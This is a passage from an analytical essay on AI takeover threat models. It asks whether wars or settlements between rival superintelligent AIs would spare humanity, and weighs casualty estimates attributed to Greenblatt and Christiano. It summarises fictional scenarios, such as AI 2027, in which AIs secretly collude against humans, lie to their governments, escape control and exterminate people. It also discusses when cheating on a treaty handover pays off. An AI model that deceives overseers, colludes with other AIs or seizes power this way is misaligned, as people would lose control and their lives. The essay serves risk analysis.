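Industrial heating is the only harm in the table that cannot come from a few hours of action, because industry would have to double about nine times before its heat threatened most complex life. A short war would not overheat the planet if it started before this expansion. If it came afterward, it might stop the machines but would not undo the damage they had already done. If the rivals had burned coal and gas to expand, the warming would last much longer, because 15% to 40% of the carbon dioxide from a large release stays in the air for more than a thousand years.

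The expansion could also continue after victory. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an AI built for war might never disarm, because it could always imagine further enemies, such as aliens or its own altered copies. It might spend most of its resources preparing for wars that never happen, which could affect the biosphere much as an endless arms race would.

### A war of six hours and a war of five years

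Two hypothetical wars show that the length of the fighting can be a poor guide to its effects. In the first, an AI knows its rival is hiding in cities but not exactly where. It fires 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, destroys the rival and stops after six hours. If the cities burned as in the matching scenario by Xia and colleagues, about 2.2 billion people would be dead or without food two years later.

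In the second war, two AIs attack each other's software for five years. They restore themselves from backups, and both stay out of power grids and hospitals. Suppose their attacks still cause ten accidents a year that each kill 100 people, for a total of 5,000 deaths. This war lasts about 7,000 times as long as the first but kills about 1/400,000 as many people.

The longer war is still dangerous, because each year gives the losing side another chance to use more destructive weapons. If the chance that one of the AIs turns to nuclear weapons is 10% each year, it is 41% over five years. A long war also gives both sides time to expand their industry. So if two wars involve the same weapons and rivals, the shorter one is usually safer.

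A fast war would also do harm by leaving people no time to prepare. They can leave a city or store food if a war builds up over weeks, but not if it starts and ends overnight. People also wouldn't have time to take over the power stations and hospitals that the defeated AI had been running.

### Which short wars would spare people?

A short war would probably spare most people if one AI were far ahead, attacked mainly through software and struck before either side had built a huge industry or arsenal. The loser's computers would also have to be separate enough from public systems for the attacker to disable them without causing a long blackout. Even a few missile strikes on isolated data centres might then kill only hundreds or thousands of people.

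For a short war to do less damage, the loser must also have no automatic means of retaliation. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an advanced military AI to include a "dead hand", a system that strikes back even after its owner is heavily damaged. If an attacker disabled the main AI within seconds but missed this system, it could win the war and set off a nuclear exchange at the same moment. A dead hand might deter the attack, but if deterrence failed, a quick victory would make things worse.

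A short war would not spare people if it burned many cities, released a contagious disease or destroyed power-grid transformers across a continent, or if the winner then destroyed every computer that might hold a copy of its enemy. Evenly matched AIs are more likely to fight in these ways, because neither can rely on a precise first strike to destroy the other.

Wars between very unequal AIs, the kind Soares expects, are therefore the most likely to be both short and mild. They would also leave nobody strong enough to restrain the winner, so the fate of human survivors would depend entirely on what it wanted.

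## Would a quick settlement spare humanity and the biosphere?

Evenly matched AIs have the most to lose from a war, so they have the most reason to settle, meaning to agree to end or prevent fighting. A settlement would come too late for most people if cities had already burned or a disease had escaped. If the AIs settled before then, people would avoid the war, but their survival would depend on what the AIs had agreed and whether either of them cared about people.

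### How peace could make people cheap to save

The hopeful argument reverses Christiano's argument about racing AIs. Once rivals have agreed to stop racing, an AI can slow down to protect people without falling behind, and both lose almost nothing by the delay. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could then be enough to save them.

Perhaps only one of the AIs would need to have this wish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would give up as much as a millionth of the prize to save everyone, while B would give up nothing for that purpose and would lose a billionth of the prize by leaving the Earth alone. If A gives B between a billionth and a millionth of the prize to leave the Earth alone, both are better off. B may hold out for nearly the full millionth, but A would still give up very little.

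If each of two AIs has an independent 50% chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one does is 75%. It falls to 50% if the AIs are so alike that either both care or neither does. That could easily happen if their developers used similar methods and data.

### Where slight concern might come from

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests two reasons why an AI that had seized power might still want people to live. One is that it might simply prefer this. He thinks it is fairly natural for a mind to come to respect the wishes of existing creatures, even if its developers don't seriously try to instil that respect. Christiano similarly expects AIs' preferences to form messily, and doubts that anyone can be confident AIs would not care at all about the civilisation that built them.

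The other reason is trade with someone who wants humans to survive. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens willing to reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also takes seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might do something our AI would value, if it predicted that our AI would spare us in return.

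In Christiano's version, people who cared about others in our position could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war, and offer resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity could not be sure it was not in such a test.

Greenblatt originally thought an AI was about 85% likely to have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, from one source or the other. He thought there was about a 20% chance that something would make a slight motivation insufficient, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. In a later reply he was a little less optimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He thought trade was 75% likely to lead them to do so if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

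These are guesses about minds nobody has built, and the case for trade also depends on beings nobody has observed. The AIs would need time to work out a trade. Greenblatt thinks they could plausibly do so before their industry killed everyone, but he is less sure they would in a case where killing people would help them win. A quick settlement would therefore help by giving the AIs time to discover any reason to spare us.

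### Could slight concern be too slight?

Many who replied to Greenblatt thought that an AI could care slightly about humans and still have a better use for everything humans need, which was the point of the comparison with peaches and apples. Another reader estimated that if keeping someone comfortable takes a hundred times their body weight in matter, an AI at the limits of technology could use that matter to do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

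Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans would destroy aliens who wanted to stay on their planet, just to turn it into computers. He thinks we might well leave them alone. The question usefully separates wanting more of something from being willing to kill for it. But the answer depends on human values, which an AI might not share.

An AI might also have too many minor concerns. Suppose it set aside a thousandth of its resources for ten million small causes, all equally important. Each would get a ten-billionth of the AI's resources. If preserving the Earth took a billionth, humanity's share would be only a tenth of what was needed, although it might still be enough for shelters.

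An AI's weak preferences could also be harmful. It might slightly prefer to redesign the Earth to be more beautiful or to contain more intelligent life, and remove us in the process. Greenblatt answered that an AI could do something destructive to the Earth and still keep humans alive, using few of its resources to do so. That would not by itself protect the biosphere, which would need an AI that cared about wild nature itself or about people who wanted to live in it.

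The reader who wrote the most pessimistic detailed reply, on Redwood Research's own site, saw no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little about humans, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. The reader put only about 1% on concern acquired in training, because developers who could instil it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This is a serious objection to any estimate that assumes a takeover. The objection is weaker if training on human writing can produce concern for humans by accident, but nobody knows how often that happens in an AI that can redesign itself.

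### Deals that leave humans out

AIs might easily make peace with one another without helping humans. In an exchange on Twitter, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked Yudkowsky why a balance of power among AIs couldn't keep society stable and its laws in force. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences could verify one another's decisions or jointly build a system they all trusted. He argued that they would therefore form a natural coalition that humans could not join.

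D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a language and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the courts mostly work. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers couldn't exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said that they wouldn't want to even if they could. Both accepted that a strong enough group could ignore everyone outside it, so their remaining disagreement was about what AIs would want.

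A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argued that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another objected that AIs could trade with humans too, particularly if people had their own AI tools, and that two AIs might find it no easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. The objection seems plausible early on, while AIs still need workers and data centres that people control, but much less plausible once people have nothing to sell.

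A third commenter compared rival AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other but still subdued other peoples. In 1520, for example, Hernán Cortés interrupted his invasion of Mexico to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He won, and most of the defeated soldiers joined him. The Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital a few weeks later, but Cortés returned with tens of thousands of local allies and captured it in August 1521.

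The comparison supports the claim that conquerors can fight among themselves and still win. It is a poor guide to what would happen to us afterwards, because the Spanish wanted people to work in their mines and fields, and AIs with enough robots would not need us for that. On the other hand, the Spanish would have had to give up a large part of what they came for to leave the Aztecs independent, whereas AIs might be able to spare the Earth by giving up a billionth of what they want.

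### Two stories in which the AIs make peace

AI 2027 is a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. They wrote it to make themselves spell out their reasoning in detail, and they explored many other versions. In one of AI 2027's two endings, the American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 both have goals that their makers did not intend, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then tells its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm heavily.

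In 2029 the AIs propose a settlement in which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both and look after everyone. The governments accept, and international monitors watch as the United States moves its chips over to the new system. But Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two old AIs' goals. By 2030 its factories have filled much of the ocean and the zones that governments set aside for them. For about three months it builds around people. Then it releases a dozen engineered diseases and sends drones to kill the survivors. It keeps brain scans of many people and the genomes of animals and plants, while laboratories and data centres cover the Earth.

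*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells another fictional story, presented as a possibility to avoid. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI. The two AIs take over the internet and announce that they are in charge. They never fight each other, but people who accept their rule fight those who reject it, and a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasantly for a while. Once robots can run the whole economy, the AIs harvest the biosphere, including the remaining people, as material and fuel for new machines.

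In both stories people die without any war between the AIs, so peace alone is not enough to save us. But the AIs' goals are invented, and neither story includes an AI that would give up even a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, so the stories are not evidence of how likely such an AI is.

In both stories, the AIs wait to kill everyone until machines can run the economy without human help. A settlement before then would leave people with some bargaining power, because the AIs would still need them. People would have to use that power while it lasted, but in these stories they don't, because life seems to be going well.

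### A settlement that merges the AIs' goals

Rivals could settle by replacing themselves with one AI that pursues a compromise between their goals, as in AI 2027. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also suggested that competing AIs might negotiate a shared utility function, which is a formula that gives every possible future a score. If A's scores are U_A and B's are U_B, one simple compromise is

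merged score = λU_A + (1 − λ)U_B

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects A's bargaining power. Humans count only if they affect U_A or U_B. If neither AI cares about us, no value of λ will help. But if A would spend a millionth of everything to save humanity, B is indifferent and λ is one half, the merged AI would spend roughly half a millionth, which is still 500 times as much as preserving the Earth might take.

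Getting there safely is difficult because either side could cheat partway through. AI 2027 describes a solution in which both sides gradually replace their old AIs with new ones loyal to the treaty. Suppose each side starts with one unit of computing power, and one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete. It would have 0.7 units left to fight the 0.3 units it had already converted and its rival's whole unit, so it would be outnumbered by nearly two to one. At 5%, the split would be only 0.95 to 1.05, so cheating is most tempting near the beginning.

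This settlement would end race pressure completely because only one AI would be left. The new AI would want to keep a clause protecting the Earth, so no outsider would need to enforce it. The danger is that the AIs might fail to transfer the concern for humans correctly when they design the new AI, and nobody would be strong enough to correct the mistake.

*AI 2027 Response* questions whether AIs could merge their goals. An AI's values may be spread throughout its design, and extracting them accurately could take too much computing. Two AIs might then prefer to fight, or agree to a kind of Russian roulette that eliminates one of them at random. Like a merger, this lottery would end the race, but it would be worse for us if only one AI cared about people. With even odds, humanity would have a 50% chance of ending up with the indifferent AI, whereas a merged AI would keep some of the caring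 AI's concern for people.

### A settlement that divides territory

The AIs could instead keep their own goals and divide up the available space. This happens in another work of fiction, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Agent-4, an escaped American AI, and Deep-2, a Chinese AI, control many weapons but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Their opponent, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and would probably win a war.

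Elara-3 makes a deal with Agent-4 and Deep-2 to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth and let Elara-3 have it. In return, Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter, with the last quarter going to Elara-3 and the humans it represents. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are the weaker side, but they get three-quarters of space by threatening people whom only Elara-3 values. Humanity still survives, which is a much better result than in AI 2027, mainly because one of the negotiators is on our side.

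Enforcing the deal initially requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only a new AI, again called Consensus-1, which polices the treaty. Until then, the agreement could collapse at any time, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plans ready. Kokotajlo says that the story feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in his group's war games.

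Dividing territory ends the race only if an AI that grows faster can't use its strength to take more territory later. In the story, Consensus-1 prevents this. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, it stops each AI from using more than its share and sends robotic police after anyone who breaks the rules. Without such an enforcer, each AI would have to keep growing to defend its border, and the part of the deal that protected the Earth would depend on the strength of the AI that wanted it.

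An AI's gain from breaking that part would depend on the timing. If both AIs already had large industries in space, seizing the Earth would add less than a billionth to the sunlight available to them, and it could start a war. If all their factories were still on the Earth, seizing it could give one AI control of everything. A quick settlement would probably come in this early period, when the AIs had the most to gain by breaking it.

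A border on the Earth also would not stop heat, smoke or gases. If one AI turned its half of the planet into a nature reserve while the other built enough reactors to add heat equal to 10% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, most complex life would probably die in both halves. A useful clause would therefore have to limit the total heat the AIs produce. A limit of 1% would allow about 1,200 terawatts, or sixty times humanity's present energy use, though even that would warm the planet. If each AI were allowed half of this and one secretly doubled its output, it would have two-thirds of all the power, but hundreds of terawatts of waste heat would be very hard to hide from an enemy with infrared satellites.

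The victims of an agreement may have no chance to object to it. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between themselves without asking anyone who lived there. Each had good reason to care where the dividing line ran, but not what the other did to the people in its share.

### An armed peace

The least ambitious settlement is a promise not to attack. Both AIs keep their goals, weapons and growing industries. This might be the easiest deal to make quickly, but it lets most of the race continue. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold power and even some want to expand industry fast, the expansion will go ahead unless they coordinate or others fight to stop it. A promise not to attack rules out the fighting and doesn't commit the AIs to coordinate on limiting expansion.

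Each AI would also have to worry that its rival would outgrow it before the peace ended, so it might refuse to slow its own growth to protect people, even if it cared about them. The two could then overheat the planet without fighting.

Only the AIs themselves could enforce the settlement, mainly by threatening to start the war it was meant to prevent. An AI indifferent to humans would never make that threat on our behalf, and one that cared about us would hesitate because the war could kill the people it wanted to protect.

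Human rivals have protected bystanders during an armed peace. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, partly because fallout was reaching people all over the world. They could easily detect most violations, and they gave up little because they carried on testing underground. AIs might similarly agree to move their dirtiest industry off the Earth once doing so took few resources. But the governments that signed the treaty were under pressure from frightened parents, and AIs might not have to answer to anyone.

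Competition could kill people even without weapons or a broken treaty. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's fictional scenarios, robots come to dominate the economy and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. Most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them. An armed peace between AIs could lead to much the same result, and more quickly, if each AI feared falling behind.

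### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if AIs whose goals conflicted with ours took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He breaks the estimate down by cause, but describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

| Cause | Large share of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
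| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but about a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover row applies only if industry has not already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity, so on average about half of humanity dies. In the later reply he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

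His estimate of deaths from the takeover may be too low if it involved a large nuclear war. When a reader worried that rival AIs would rush to seize power by provoking such a war, he guessed that it would kill less than a quarter of humanity and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. That is far below Xia and colleagues' famine estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, so his guess could be right only if the war produced much less soot than they assumed or a relief effort fed people very effectively.

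Another reader put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, far higher than Greenblatt's figure. The reader argued that AIs would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because humans would fight back against an industry that was making the planet unlivable, and the AIs would then have to lose or exterminate them. The reader compared this to airliner crashes, in which it is fairly unusual for about half the passengers to die.

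The 89% seems to come from three guesses about the future as a whole: a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. If about half of humanity dies in the middle case, expected deaths are 33% overall. Dividing this by the 37% chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives 89%. But this assumes that no future with few deaths involves a takeover. If a tenth of those futures did, the figure would fall to about 76%. The comparison with aircraft is also doubtful, because everybody on a plane hits the ground together, whereas a famine or a blackout can kill most people in one country and few in another.

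Christiano's estimate that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions is closer to Greenblatt's. Another commenter under the same post started with a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people and later cut this to about 20%, a change large enough to suggest that these estimates have little basis.

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for war between AIs. Christiano calls conflict between them the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, but he does not say how likely. If his four reasons covered every case and didn't overlap, conflict would account for at least a quarter of his 50%, or about 12%. In Greenblatt's estimate, an industrial race between AIs is one of several things that together have about a 20% chance of making slight concern insufficient, so the race alone must be less likely to do so.

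Greenblatt's figures also leave out settlements in which AIs gain their power through deals with humans and largely keep their word, because he does not count these as takeovers. His 50% would therefore exclude an agreement like Elara-3's, in which humans keep the Earth and a quarter of space.
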